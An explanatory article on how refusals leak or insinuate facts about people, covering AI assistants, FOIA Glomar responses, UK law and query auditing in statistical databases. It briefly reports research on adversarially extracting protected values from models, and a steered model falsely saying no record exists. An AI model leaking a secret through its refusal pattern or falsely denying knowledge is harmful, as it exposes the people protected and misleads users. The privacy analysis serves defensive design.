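# When an AI's refusal reveals or implies something about a person

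## How a refusal can give something away

An automated system can disclose a fact about someone by declining to answer a question about them. Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read the personnel files. An employee asks whether a colleague is under investigation, and the assistant replies "no". The employee tries a dozen more names and gets the same reply. Then the employee asks about another colleague, and the assistant replies "I can't discuss that". The assistant has followed its instruction to keep investigations confidential, but the employee now has good reason to think that this colleague is under investigation.

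The investigation is the *protected fact*, the fact about a person that the refusal should keep private. *Selective refusal* means refusing a question about one person while answering the same question about another. If the employee guesses correctly, the refusal has revealed the protected fact, but a wrong guess, perhaps because the colleague shares a surname with someone who is under investigation, makes an innocent person the subject of office gossip. Operators of public archives, clinics, statistical databases and search engines, which also decline some questions about people, faced both problems before chatbots existed.

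### Refusals, abstentions and filters

A *refusal* is a reply in which a system declines to give what the user asked for. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals ranging from brief, unexplained denials to replies that give reasons, suggest alternatives or criticise the request. An *abstention* is a reply in which the system says it does not know the answer, rather than declining to give it.

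Researchers disagree about whether abstention includes refusal. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including both "I don't know" and "I can't help with that." *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, by Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), says that a model that refuses could have answered, while a model that abstains lacks a sound basis for an answer. This narrower usage is better when someone asks about a person, because "I don't know" suggests that the system has no information about that person, while "I can't discuss that" leaves open the possibility that it does.

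The wording of a reply is an imperfect guide to what produced it, though. Lim and colleagues found two directions in the internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) of three language models. The "abstention" direction separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones, and the "refusal" direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers then pushed the models along each direction while asking who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, and the question came from a set that the models would normally answer. Llama 3.1 denied that there was any record of such a person when pushed along the abstention direction, and replied "I can't provide information on that" when pushed along the refusal direction. A language model's claim that there is no record may therefore be false, and an asker who sees only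 the text cannot tell.

Software also has trouble telling a refusal from an ordinary negative answer. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) studies models whose developers have tried to make them forget particular facts, and it uses an automatic method to detect refusals. The method's pattern for refusals matched negative answers such as "there is no information about her pseudonyms", so it needed extra rules to exclude them.

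Refusals can arise at several points in an AI system, and where a refusal arises affects what an asker can learn from it. Some come from training, in which a developer uses examples and feedback to make the model decline certain kinds of request, usually without any list of names. OpenAI describes the behaviour it trains for in its published Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while outside developers direct their own applications within those boundaries. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which training a model to abstain made it more conservative and increased mistaken refusals, so some people will be refused for reasons unrelated to them.

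Other refusals come from written instructions that the company running an application places ahead of the user's question. The personnel assistant's order not to discuss investigations would be one. Users often cannot see these instructions, and an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) notes that users may not know they exist. Researchers can also use instructions to adjust how readily a model declines. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) used a graded set, and the most cautious instruction told the model that leaving a question unanswered was better than risking a wrong answer.

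An instruction to keep a secret is weak because the secret is often in the text the model is working from. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested this by giving models a protected value and then trying to extract it. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 adversarial trials, and in 27 of those 52 the model quoted it while refusing. Better-worded refusals would have prevented those 27 disclosures, but better wording would not fix the personnel assistant's refusal, which reveals a secret without stating it.

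The remaining source is an *output filter*, a separate program that checks a model's text and blocks it before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, lists refusals by separate classifiers as well as refusals that the model writes. A classifier's refusal includes a label for the policy category behind it, such as "cyber". Google Cloud also returns a reason when its software stops a reply, such as forbidden terms or sensitive personal information.

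Those labels help developers, but they can also help a curious user. If a filter reads the answer, whether it blocks depends on what the answer contains, while a filter that reads only the question blocks the same question whatever the true answer is. In *Disable Gemini SPII*, a post on a Google Cloud forum, a developer complained that when users tried to extract a social security number from a document, the system stopped and gave sensitive personal information as the reason. A user who did not know whether the document contained such a number would now have some reason to think it did, but not proof, since the filter may have misfired or the model may have invented a number.

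### How much a refusal reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Imagine an assistant that answers general questions about people, such as where they work, and whose answers never mention criminal records. One person in a hundred has a record. The assistant refuses to discuss 95% of the people who have one and 2% of the people who do not. The probability that a person has a record, given a refusal, is

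$$P(\text{record} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{record})\,P(\text{record})}{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{record})\,P(\text{record}) + P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{no record})\,P(\text{no record})}$$

$$= \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0095}{0.0293} \approx 0.32.$$

The refusal has raised the probability that the person has a record from 1% to about 32%. Among 10,000 people, 100 have a record, and the assistant refuses for 95 of them. It also refuses for 198 of the 9,900 who have none. So 95 of the 293 refusals, or about 32%, concern someone with a record.

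An answer also reveals something about a person. The assistant answers for 9,707 people, only 5 of whom have a record, so an ordinary reply about someone's job lowers the probability that they have a record from 1% to about 0.05%. An operator therefore cannot fix the system by looking only at refusals, because every answer that nearly clears one person makes a refusal for the next one more suspicious.

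The result depends on the ratio between the two refusal rates, which here is 95 to 2, or 47.5. If the rates are equal, they cancel out of the formula and the probability stays at 1%, whether the system refuses everyone, no one or a random half. The table keeps the rate for people with a record at 95% and varies the rate for everyone else.

| Refusal rate for people without a record | Such people refused, out of 9,900 | Probability of a record after a refusal |
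|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 91% |
| 2% | 198 | 32% |
| 10% | 990 | 9% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 2% |
| 95% | 9,405 | 1% |

A very accurate system, one that hardly ever refuses without cause, is therefore the most revealing. Refusing more often can make it safe, but in the last row this means withholding harmless answers about 9,405 people. If the question is about someone's job, the system can equalise the rates without withholding those answers by answering for everybody, including people with a record. If the question is whether someone has a record, a truthful answer would disclose the protected fact, so the system has to refuse for everyone.

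The probability can be higher than 32%. An asker who already suspected a record, and put the chance at 10%, should put it at 84% after the same refusal. A language model may also reply differently when a user repeats a question. If each attempt were an independent draw at the rates above, two refusals in a row would raise the probability from 1% to about 96%. Repetition adds nothing if the model refuses every time for the same people, as it would if a filter blocked their names.

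### What the asker can learn

The asker in that example learned that a record is much more likely to exist than it had seemed, though still less likely than not. The existence of a record can be sensitive even if its contents stay secret. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the US office that mediates disputes over requests for government records, explains that when an agency withholds a file in the ordinary way, it confirms that the file exists. If the file comes from a criminal investigation, people are likely to think worse of the person it names. Agencies can avoid this with a *Glomar response*, which neither confirms nor denies that the requested records exist.

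In other cases, everyone knows that the record exists, and the refusal reveals what the answer would have been. For example, if every employee has a disciplinary file and the assistant reports "no warnings" for those with a clean one but declines to answer for the rest, the asker can infer from a refusal that the employee has at least one warning.

A refusal can also show that a system holds a person's data. An assistant that searches a clinic's patient files might reply "I can't share patient information" for some names and "I have no information about that person" for others. Anyone who compares the two replies can tell who is a patient, even without learning a diagnosis, and some patients may want to hide that they go to that clinic. Working out whether a person's data is in a dataset, a document store or a model's training data is called *membership inference*.

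### Leaks, insinuations and a test for telling them apart

A *leak* is a true inference about a protected fact that the pattern of refusals makes possible. An *insinuation* is an inference about a person that people draw from a refusal even though the refusal is no evidence for it. For example, if an assistant declines to discuss criminal allegations against any private individual, a user who asks about a neighbour will get a refusal whatever the neighbour has done. If the user concludes from the refusal that the neighbour must have something to hide, that conclusion is an insinuation.

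The 198 people without a record who drew a refusal in the worked example fall between the two. The refusal was evidence of a record, so an asker who put the chance of one at a third reasoned correctly, but an asker who took it as certain would be wrong about all 198. These people come under suspicion because the refusals leak information about others, which would not happen if the assistant treated everyone alike.

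Leaks and insinuations need different remedies. An operator can stop a leak only by changing when the system refuses or answers. Politer wording does not help, because the asker learns by comparing replies. With an insinuation, the pattern of refusals does not need to change, but the operator still has to make people aware of it, for instance by stating the rule in the refusal.

A sound pattern of refusals follows a *consistent refusal policy*, which bases the decision to refuse on the question and on public facts, never on the protected fact. The personnel assistant would follow one if it declined every question about whether a particular employee was under investigation. The whole staff would then form an *anonymity set*, a group about whom the assistant gives the same reply, so the reply singles out none of them. A small set gives less protection, because if it has only three members and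 the asker hears elsewhere that one of them is under investigation, all three are suspects. The drawback of the larger set is that the assistant can no longer give a truthful "no" about several thousand employees.

One test of a refusal is whether the asker could have predicted it without knowing the protected fact. Database researchers have a formal version of this test, but the informal one settles many cases. The personnel assistant's single refusal fails because nobody could have predicted it without knowing about the investigation. Anybody who knew the rule could have predicted the refusal about the neighbour, so that one passes. Selective refusal can also pass. An assistant that declines to give the home addresses of private citizens but gives the official address of a head of government is treating people differently on grounds that anyone can look up.

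Random refusals give nothing away, even though no one can predict them. If a system refuses 5% of questions at random, someone who knows the protected fact is no better at predicting a particular refusal than someone who doesn't. It is harder to account for what the asker knows about the refusal rule. Suppose the personnel assistant said on Monday that a colleague was not under investigation, but declines to answer the same question on Thursday. Either an investigation has begun or the company has changed its policy for everyone, and the employee can find out which by asking about somebody else.

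## Freedom of information law and the Glomar response

American government agencies faced the personnel assistant's problem in the 1970s. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Withholding a record in the ordinary way confirms that it exists, so agencies needed another reply for cases where the record's existence was secret.

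### Phillippi v. CIA

In March 1975 several news organisations reported that the Hughes Glomar Explorer, publicly listed as a private company's research ship, belonged to the US government. The CIA had used it to try to raise a Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. Further stories described how the agency had tried to persuade the press not to publish. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, asked the CIA for its records of those contacts with the press. The CIA would not say whether it had any, saying that the answer was itself classified.

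Her case reached the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many disputes over government records. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Judge Wright (1976) wrote that it was as if the agency had refused to show her a document reading either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not". On this view, whether the agency has records is itself information that an exemption can cover.

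Phillippi objected to how the trial judge had upheld the CIA's reply, after reading two sealed affidavits that her lawyers could not see. She did not dispute that national security could sometimes justify such a reply. The appeals court agreed with her objection and sent the case back. It held that before a judge could turn to secret evidence, the CIA had to explain its position in a public affidavit, in as much detail as possible, and Phillippi had to have a chance to test the explanation. Judge MacKinnon dissented, arguing that the CIA's own statute already exempted it from any law that would require it to disclose what its staff do. The CIA thus lost on procedure in the case that gave the reply its name, but according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1981), the same court later held that FOIA did not require the agency to disclose the documents about its efforts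 to suppress the story.

### Why the reply has to be the same either way

If an agency answers "no records" when it has none and "exempt" when it has some, every "exempt" confirms that records exist. Replacing "exempt" with "we can neither confirm nor deny" reveals just as much if the agency still answers "no records" whenever it has none.

| Agency's practice | Reply if it has records | Reply if it has none | What the requester learns |
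|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary withholding | "Exempt" | "No records" | Whether records exist |
| Glomar response only when records exist | "Neither confirm nor deny" | "No records" | Whether records exist |
| Glomar response in both cases | "Neither confirm nor deny" | "Neither confirm nor deny" | Nothing |

The D.C. Circuit returned to this point in July 2025, when it upheld Glomar responses from six agencies. The Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability (PPSA), a civil liberties group, had asked the six agencies for records about 48 named people, all current or former members of the congressional intelligence committees. It wanted to know about "upstreaming", the collection of messages as they cross the internet's main networks, and "unmasking", in which an official asks for the name of an American left anonymous in a surveillance report.

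In *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Millett (2025) took an example from a National Security Agency declaration. An agency tells a requester that it has no intelligence on Persons A and B, then declines to answer about Person C. The requester can infer from the refusal that C has been a target, has been in touch with a target or has turned up in an intercepted message. Denials also do harm in surveillance cases, because a foreign intelligence service would learn from them that people like A and B can talk safely.

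PPSA also argued that the agencies should have searched their files before replying. Millett answered that FOIA requires searches only as a means to disclosing or withholding something, and that an agency could not report the result of this search without defeating the purpose of the reply. Skipping the search also prevents the reply from depending on whether records exist, since an official who has not looked does not know, though the court did not discuss this advantage. Anyone who had read the request could have predicted the response, a test the personnel assistant failed.

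### When the record is about a person

Two of FOIA's exemptions protect personal privacy. Exemption 6 covers personnel, medical and similar files whose disclosure would be a "clearly unwarranted" invasion of privacy. Exemption 7(C) covers law-enforcement records and is easier to meet, because the agency need only show that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause an unwarranted invasion of privacy.

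Agencies can base a Glomar response on either exemption. Investigators' files name witnesses and informants as well as suspects, so people who appear in them may face undeserved stigma. The FBI therefore sends a standard letter to anyone who requests records about somebody else. The court opinion in *Greenspan vs USA* (2025) quotes one, in which the FBI called the letter its "standard response to such requests" and warned the reader not to infer that records did or did not exist. The warning is meant to prevent an insinuation, and it can be honest only if the FBI sends the same letter whatever its files contain.

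Revealing that nobody has intercepted a person's messages may help a spy, but in a privacy case, revealing that nobody has investigated a scientist seems to harm no one. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an animal rights group, made this argument to the D.C. Circuit in 2014.

PETA said that in 2005 it placed an undercover investigator in a laboratory at Auburn University in Alabama, and that over eight months the investigator documented violations of animal welfare law and misuse of federal money. In 2007 it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded animal research there, for all materials related to investigations into complaints about three named researchers. NIH gave a Glomar response. A year later PETA asked for any confidentiality agreement between NIH and Auburn about an investigation of one of the three researchers "and colleagues", and NIH gave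 another Glomar response.

Judge Srinivasan (2014), in *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. National Institutes of Health*, upheld NIH's Glomar response for any records that would show an investigation of the three researchers PETA had named. PETA had pointed out that confirming such records existed would not reveal which of the three NIH had investigated. The court accepted that this might reduce the harm somewhat, but said suspicion would still fall on all three.

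PETA argued that nobody had a privacy interest in concealing some of the records NIH might have, such as a memo saying that it had received a complaint and decided not to investigate for lack of money. Srinivasan replied that if NIH had to acknowledge such memos but could give a Glomar response whenever it had investigated, people would realise that a Glomar response meant an investigation. NIH could therefore give one in both situations. This is the legal case for a consistent refusal policy. The drawback is that, to protect researchers it has investigated, the agency may withhold a fact that would clear those it has not.

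But the court did not let NIH give that reply to the whole request. A complaint about the researchers might have led NIH to investigate something else, such as whether Auburn's animal care committee was doing its job. Acknowledging such an investigation would not reveal whether NIH had also investigated the researchers, so NIH had to search for records of one. Srinivasan added that PETA could ask how NIH uses confidentiality agreements in general, without tying the question to particular people. Requesters can ask much of what they legitimately want to know about an agency in this general form, without risk to anyone named in its files.

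How much this helps depends on how broadly a court reads the request. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observed that the D.C. Circuit distinguished the PETA case in 2025. The court refused to read PPSA's request as covering policy documents about unmasking and upstreaming, so the six agencies did not have to look for any.

### A person who had already spoken

Eighteen days after the PETA decision, the same court ruled on a request about Tom DeLay, a former House majority leader. The FBI had opened a corruption investigation into the lobbyist Jack Abramoff in 2004. It led to 21 guilty pleas or convictions, including those of two former senior aides to DeLay. The FBI never said whether it was investigating DeLay himself, but he announced in August 2010 that the Justice Department had decided not to charge him.

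Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, then asked the FBI for witness statements and investigation reports. Within three days, the bureau declined to release anything and added its usual disclaimer about whether records existed. During the lawsuit, it admitted having records but still withheld all of them.

In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Henderson (2014) distinguished the fact that the FBI had investigated DeLay from the contents of the files. DeLay had announced the investigation himself, so confirming it would do no further harm and a Glomar response was inappropriate. He still had a substantial privacy interest in the contents, but Henderson also found a "weighty" public interest in how the FBI and the Justice Department had handled a case involving such a prominent politician. Because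 both interests were substantial, the department could not withhold the whole file as a category. It had to justify what it was withholding in more detail, though the court expected that some of the material would stay secret.

The PETA case also involved earlier public statements. The Department of Agriculture had released PETA's complaint and a report that found it "partially valid", and Auburn's general counsel had written that PETA's activities had led to an NIH investigation. Srinivasan held that the researchers still had a privacy interest, because neither they nor NIH had said anything publicly and confirmation by NIH would carry an additional stigma.

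The two results differ mainly because of who had spoken. Anyone who had read the letter from Auburn already had good reason to believe that NIH was investigating, so by Bayes' rule a "yes" from NIH could not have raised the probability by much. But the court was counting a harm that this calculation leaves out. A scientist can dispute a rumour or a letter from a university lawyer, but an official statement from the body that pays for the research is much harder to live down.

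An exception for DeLay is compatible with a consistent policy because it rests on a public fact. The same is true of an exception for people who have died, which OGIS lists among the circumstances in which agencies generally should not give a Glomar response. OGIS also lists consent, but an exception for people who consent can cast suspicion on those who don't. If rumour links two politicians to an investigation and one signs a waiver so that the FBI can say it has no records, people will wonder why the other has not, even though the FBI has revealed nothing about the second politician.

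### What counts as official acknowledgment

A requester can defeat a Glomar response by showing that the government has already made the secret public. The D.C. Circuit set out the usual test in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* in 1990. The requested information must be as specific as the information released earlier and must match it. The earlier release must also have been official and documented, so press speculation and leaks do not count.

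In *Wolf v. CIA* (2007) the court applied the official acknowledgment test to a Glomar response. The requester must show that the agency has officially acknowledged that the records exist, but need not show that it has disclosed their contents. The request concerned Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician murdered in 1948. The CIA's director had read to Congress that year from dispatches that mentioned Gaitán, and the court held that he had thus officially acknowledged that the agency had records about Gaitán.

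A case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union extended the test slightly. In 2010 the ACLU asked the CIA for records about the use of drones to kill targeted individuals. The CIA declined to say whether it had any, because an answer would show whether it was interested in drone strikes. By the time of the appeal, President Obama had discussed the strikes in an online forum, his counterterrorism adviser had given a speech about them, and Leon Panetta, while director of the CIA, had called them "very precise". None of the three had said that the CIA held documents on the subject.

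In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), Judge Garland thought it implausible that Panetta could have vouched for the strikes' precision if the agency had no documents about them. The court refused to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible." An official statement can therefore defeat a Glomar response without mentioning records, if it leaves only one believable answer about whether they exist.

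An acknowledgment by one agency does not generally bind another, unless it comes from the other's parent body. A statement by the president therefore binds the CIA, but one by the Department of Agriculture did not bind NIH. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal support, described a later case in which the Committee to Protect Journalists argued that the State Department had confirmed that no relevant records existed. The D.C. Circuit would not attribute the department's disclosures to the intelligence agencies, although one of the department's bureaus belongs to the intelligence community. The rule prevents one office's disclosure from exposing the others' secrets, but it also allows an agency to keep refusing to confirm something that anyone can read in another agency's letter.

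### The United Kingdom's duty to confirm or deny

American judges developed the Glomar response. Garland called it "in large measure a judicial construct", drawn from the purpose of FOIA's exemptions rather than their wording, and PPSA (2025) stressed in an application to the Supreme Court that the lower courts, starting with the D.C. Circuit, had allowed it. In the United Kingdom, Parliament wrote the equivalent into the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 1 gives a requester the right to learn whether a public authority holds the information and a separate right to receive it. The Act calls the authority's obligation under the first right "the duty to confirm or deny", and an exemption can remove that duty as well as the duty to disclose.

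For personal data, section 40 removes the duty to confirm or deny holding information when doing so would itself break the data protection principles. For example, someone might ask a police force for any fraud complaints against a named neighbour. A "yes" would disclose that somebody had accused the neighbour of a crime, so the force may decline to say whether it has any.

An American court in this position weighs the neighbour's privacy against the public's interest in what its government is doing. A British authority must decide whether data protection law would permit the confirmation. For ordinary personal data, that often depends on whether somebody has a legitimate interest in knowing and whether the neighbour's rights override it. Disclosing data about alleged offences must also meet a further legal condition, which a request made out of curiosity will rarely do. One such condition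 covers data that people have plainly made public about themselves, so an announcement like DeLay's would matter in Britain too.

Guidance from the Information Commissioner, who handles complaints under the Act, tells authorities to decide whether to use the reply by considering what a confirmation or denial would reveal in theory, not whether they hold the information. They should use it consistently over a series of requests, even when they hold nothing, because requesters will otherwise learn to read it as a "yes". An authority can give the reply even if only one of the two answers would be harmful. This rules out PETA's objection, since a British authority may withhold a harmless "no" so that its refusals do not reveal a harmful "yes".

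### Objections

An agency that withholds documents in the ordinary way must usually list or describe them and give its reasons, which the requester can then challenge. An agency that gives a Glomar response can't list anything, so courts instead require the kind of public affidavit that Phillippi won. Their review of it is not very strict. The agency's explanation has to be "logical or plausible" and reasonably specific, and contrary evidence or signs of bad faith can undermine it. On national security, judges largely defer to the agency's predictions of harm. The affidavit also has to make sense whether or not any records exist, because otherwise it would reveal the answer. The agency can therefore use it to defend its general practice, but not to show that this particular file contained anything worth protecting.

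A judge can check the agency's affidavit by reviewing material in private. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises a March 2026 ruling in *Pickering v. CIA*, a case in which the CIA would not say whether a particular FBI form existed. The judge in western New York kept an order for private review in place but changed how material would be submitted, so that the review would not defeat the purpose of the Glomar response. If the agency openly delivered a document to the judge, it would reveal that the document existed.

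Critics also object that the reply can hide misconduct. A writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found the Glomar responses he had received extremely concerning because they might conceal surveillance of domestic groups or media organisations. He knew of no case that had tested whether an agency could use the national security version to conceal such surveillance.

For privacy claims, the courts reply that they weigh the public interest, as Henderson did for the DeLay files. CREW had not alleged any wrongdoing by the FBI and did not need to. Requesters who argue for disclosure because officials behaved improperly face a harder test. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that they must produce evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe the impropriety might have happened. The best evidence may be in the file they are requesting. The objection is strongest for classified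 records, because courts ask whether disclosure would damage national security and do not weigh the public benefit.

Agencies' annual reports generally leave out Glomar responses, so it is hard to judge whether agencies overuse them. The fullest count, in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *We FOIA’d every federal agency for their ‘Glomar’ responses*, covers fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Nearly 300 agencies and parts of agencies supplied figures, and just over a third had used the reply at least once. Together they gave more than 5,000 Glomar responses, or about 1,000 a year, while the federal government received roughly 800,000 requests a year.

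The National Security Agency accounted for more than 2,700 of the Glomar responses. The Air Force's investigations office followed with 608, the US Marshals Service with 282 and the Department of Veterans Affairs with 202. Outside the National Security Agency, the Glomar response is mostly used about people, since 79.2% of the responses cited the law-enforcement exemption and 65.8% cited Exemption 6, which covers personal privacy. Many cited both.

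The true total is higher, possibly much higher, because the FBI and the CIA both use the reply often, but the FBI refused to supply figures and the CIA had not yet provided any. The count also doesn't show how many of the responses were justified. MuckRock's *Glomar Denial*, a guide for people appealing against refusals, notes that the practice has spread to less secretive bodies, including the tax service, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and some local agencies.

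Courts have sometimes stopped an agency from applying the Glomar response too widely. The Customs Service once gave it to every request that named an individual, which prevented leaks because every named person got the same answer. The magazine *The Nation* asked the service about offers by Ross Perot, a presidential candidate, to help it catch drug smugglers. In 1995 the D.C. Circuit held that the policy was too broad, because it also covered records whose existence would have embarrassed nobody, and Perot had talked about his offers in public.

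CREW has a similar complaint against the Justice Department. Its lawsuit began with a request about the department's closed investigation of Matt Gaetz, a former congressman, but it also cites six Glomar responses to requests about other investigations that were already public, including those of former New York mayor Rudy Giuliani and former interior secretary Ryan Zinke. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Loren AliKhan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let CREW's claim of a blanket policy go forward. The department had argued that each of its divisions handles its own requests, but the judge reasoned that they might all be following the same guidance.

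A year later, on 30 March 2026, AliKhan ruled that CREW had not proved a broad unlawful policy. FOIA Advisor reports that she did identify potentially erroneous practices at the FBI and the department's Criminal Division that could support narrower claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ May Be Acting ‘Inconsistently’ on FOIA Matters, Judge Says* (2026), she wrote that parts of the department "appear to be acting inconsistently" with the Act. The department must continue defending the suit.

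A Glomar response can also outlast the reason for it. One part of the law-enforcement exemption protects pending proceedings, which must still be pending when the court decides. In *JW v DOJ* (2025), a suit by Judicial Watch, the judge noted that the special counsel's prosecutions had ended since the Justice Department filed its defence. Those prosecutions were public, so the department could change its answer without revealing them. If an investigation were secret, an agency that dropped the Glomar response as soon as the case closed would reveal that the investigation had existed.

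Even if a requester gets past a Glomar response, the agency can still claim exemptions for the records themselves. The D.C. Circuit (2026) recounted an example in a July judgment on a suit by Accuracy in Media, a media watchdog. The FBI had withdrawn its Glomar response partway through the litigation and searched its files, then later acknowledged that it had the records and withheld them in full.

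## Databases that refuse queries

A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the average salary in a department, while keeping each person's value secret. Its operator can easily recognise and refuse a request for one person's salary. It is harder to stop someone from combining the answers to several harmless questions. If Ann, Bob and Cy together earn 210,000 and Ann and Bob together earn 120,000, then Cy earns 90,000, although neither question was about Cy alone.

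*Query auditing* is a defence against this. A program called an auditor compares each new question with the earlier questions and answers, then either gives the exact answer or refuses to answer. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* distinguish offline auditing, which checks a finished list of answers for a privacy breach, from online auditing, which must prevent a breach by ruling on each question as it arrives.

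An online auditor built in the obvious way can disclose the values it is protecting through its denials. Such an auditor works out the true answer, adds it to the list, runs the offline check and denies the question if the check finds a breach. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) demonstrated the problem in *Denials leak information*. They first presented the result at a conference in 2005.

### The highest salary

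Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy all have different salaries, and the asker knows this. The database has already given the highest of the three salaries as 90. This doesn't disclose anyone's salary, because any of the three could earn 90. The asker then requests the higher of Ann's and Bob's salaries.

If Ann or Bob earns 90, the answer is 90. The asker learns that Cy earns less than that, but not how much less, and still can't tell whether Ann or Bob is the top earner. If Cy earns 90, the answer is a smaller number, say 70, which would reveal Cy's exact salary because somebody earns 90 and it is neither Ann nor Bob. An auditor that checks the true answer therefore denies the question only if Cy earns 90. But the asker can reason in the same way, so the denial reveals Cy's exact salary too.

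If each of the three was equally likely to be the top earner, the denial raises the probability that Cy earns 90 from 1/3 to 1.

Someone could use this trick on a whole payroll. The asker divides the staff into groups of four and requests the highest salary in each group, then leaves one person out and requests the highest among the other three. If the salaries are in random order, the omitted person is the top earner in a quarter of the groups, and the auditor refuses to answer for those groups. The asker then leaves out a second person in each remaining group and requests the highest salary of the last two, which the auditor refuses to give in another quarter of the original groups. The asker now knows one exact salary in half the groups, or an eighth of the staff's salaries.

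Yes-or-no facts are even more exposed. A database might count how many people in a group have a disease. For a group of two, a count of 0 or 2 would reveal whether each person has it, so the auditor answers only when the count is 1. The asker can therefore tell from a denial that the two people have the same status, and from an answer that they differ. The asker can find out who matches whom by asking about Ann and Bob, then Bob and Cy, and so on down the list. Learning one person's status then reveals everyone else's.

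Refusals can reveal more when a database takes different kinds of question. In an example that Shmatikov takes from Nissim, the database gives the total of three people's values as 15 and then denies a request for the largest. It would deny that request only if all three values were 5, so the denial discloses all of them.

### Deciding without the true answer

Kenthapadi and colleagues' remedy is *simulatable auditing*, in which the decision to deny a question uses only the past questions, the past answers and the new question. The asker has the same information and could run the same program to predict every denial, so the asker learns nothing new about the data from a denial. This formalizes the question of whether someone could have predicted a refusal without knowing the protected fact. An agency that gives a Glomar response without searching its files meets the same condition.

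The auditor decides by considering every set of salaries that fits the answers so far. It denies the new question if the true answer would reveal somebody's salary in any of those sets. After the first answer about Ann, Bob and Cy, Cy might earn 90, so the auditor denies the question about Ann and Bob no matter who actually earns 90.

| Who earns 90 | Higher of Ann's and Bob's salaries | Auditor that checks the true answer | Simulatable auditor |
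|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | Answers | Denies |
| Bob | 90 | Answers | Denies |
| Cy | Less than 90 | Denies | Denies |

In the first two rows, the database denies the query even though an answer would have been safe. If each person is equally likely to be the top earner, two-thirds of the denials withhold a harmless answer.

The auditor can still answer many questions. Suppose the asker requests the highest salary among Ann, Bob, Cy and two more colleagues, Dee and Eve. If the answer is 90, the top earner is still Ann, Bob or Cy, and if it is higher, the top earner is Dee or Eve. Neither answer identifies the top earner, so the auditor responds. If the asker adds only Dee to the original three, any answer above 90 would be Dee's exact salary, so the auditor has to refuse even if Dee earns 40.

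Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that an auditor can do this efficiently for questions about maximums. There are infinitely many possible answers, but the auditor only needs to consider how the new answer compares with the earlier ones. After ten different answers, for example, the auditor has only 21 cases to check, because the new answer can equal one of the ten, fall in one of the nine gaps between them, or be lower or higher than all of them.

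Sums are easier because, if a salary can be any number, whether a set of totals reveals someone's salary depends only on which people each total covers. Subtracting the total for Ann and Bob from the total for Ann, Bob and Cy always gives Cy's salary. The standard auditor for sums therefore never needed the true answers and was already simulatable.

Denials of sums may also be rare in a large database, according to *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* by Nabar, Marthi and colleagues. Each total gives the asker one equation, and it normally takes about as many equations as there are people to work out anyone's salary. But someone with a legitimate interest in small, overlapping groups may get a denial on the second question.

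### Partial disclosure

So far, a breach has meant that the asker learns a value exactly. An answer that narrowed Cy's salary to between 89.9 and 90.1 would not count as a breach under this definition, although few people in Cy's position would feel their privacy was intact.

Denials can narrow values this way too. In another of Shmatikov's examples, three people have scores between 0 and 100, and the auditor has to stop the asker from learning any score to within one point. The auditor denies a request for the total of the first two scores, so the asker can infer that both are near 0 or both are near 100. It then gives the total of the second and third scores as 50. The second score therefore can't be near 100, so the first two are both between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

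Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore moved to a probabilistic definition of compromise. It compares how likely the asker should think it is that a person's value lies in some small interval, before and after seeing the answers. The ratio has to stay within limits set by a tolerance $\lambda$:

$$1-\lambda \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{value in interval} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{value in interval})} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

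With $\lambda = 0.2$, a 10% chance that someone earns between 80 and 85 can fall no lower than 8% and rise no higher than 12.5%. This definition is much stricter for small groups. After the first answer about Ann, Bob and Cy, each had a one-in-three chance of earning exactly 90, so an auditor using this definition would normally have denied that question too.

The probabilistic definition can be more permissive for yes-or-no facts. If a count of the people with a disease among 1,000 patients came to 1,000, it would reveal everyone's diagnosis. An auditor that denies a question whenever some possible answer would be a breach must therefore deny every count. Kenthapadi and colleagues' definition allows a small probability of a breach, so the auditor can ignore sufficiently unlikely answers.

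They showed that an auditor can handle sums under this definition without using the true data. The auditor draws many random datasets that fit the past answers, computes the new answer for each, and refuses the question if too many of those answers would shift the probabilities about somebody beyond the limits. This takes more computation and relies on an assumption about how the values are distributed. If the asker knows more than the auditor assumes, the guarantee may not hold.

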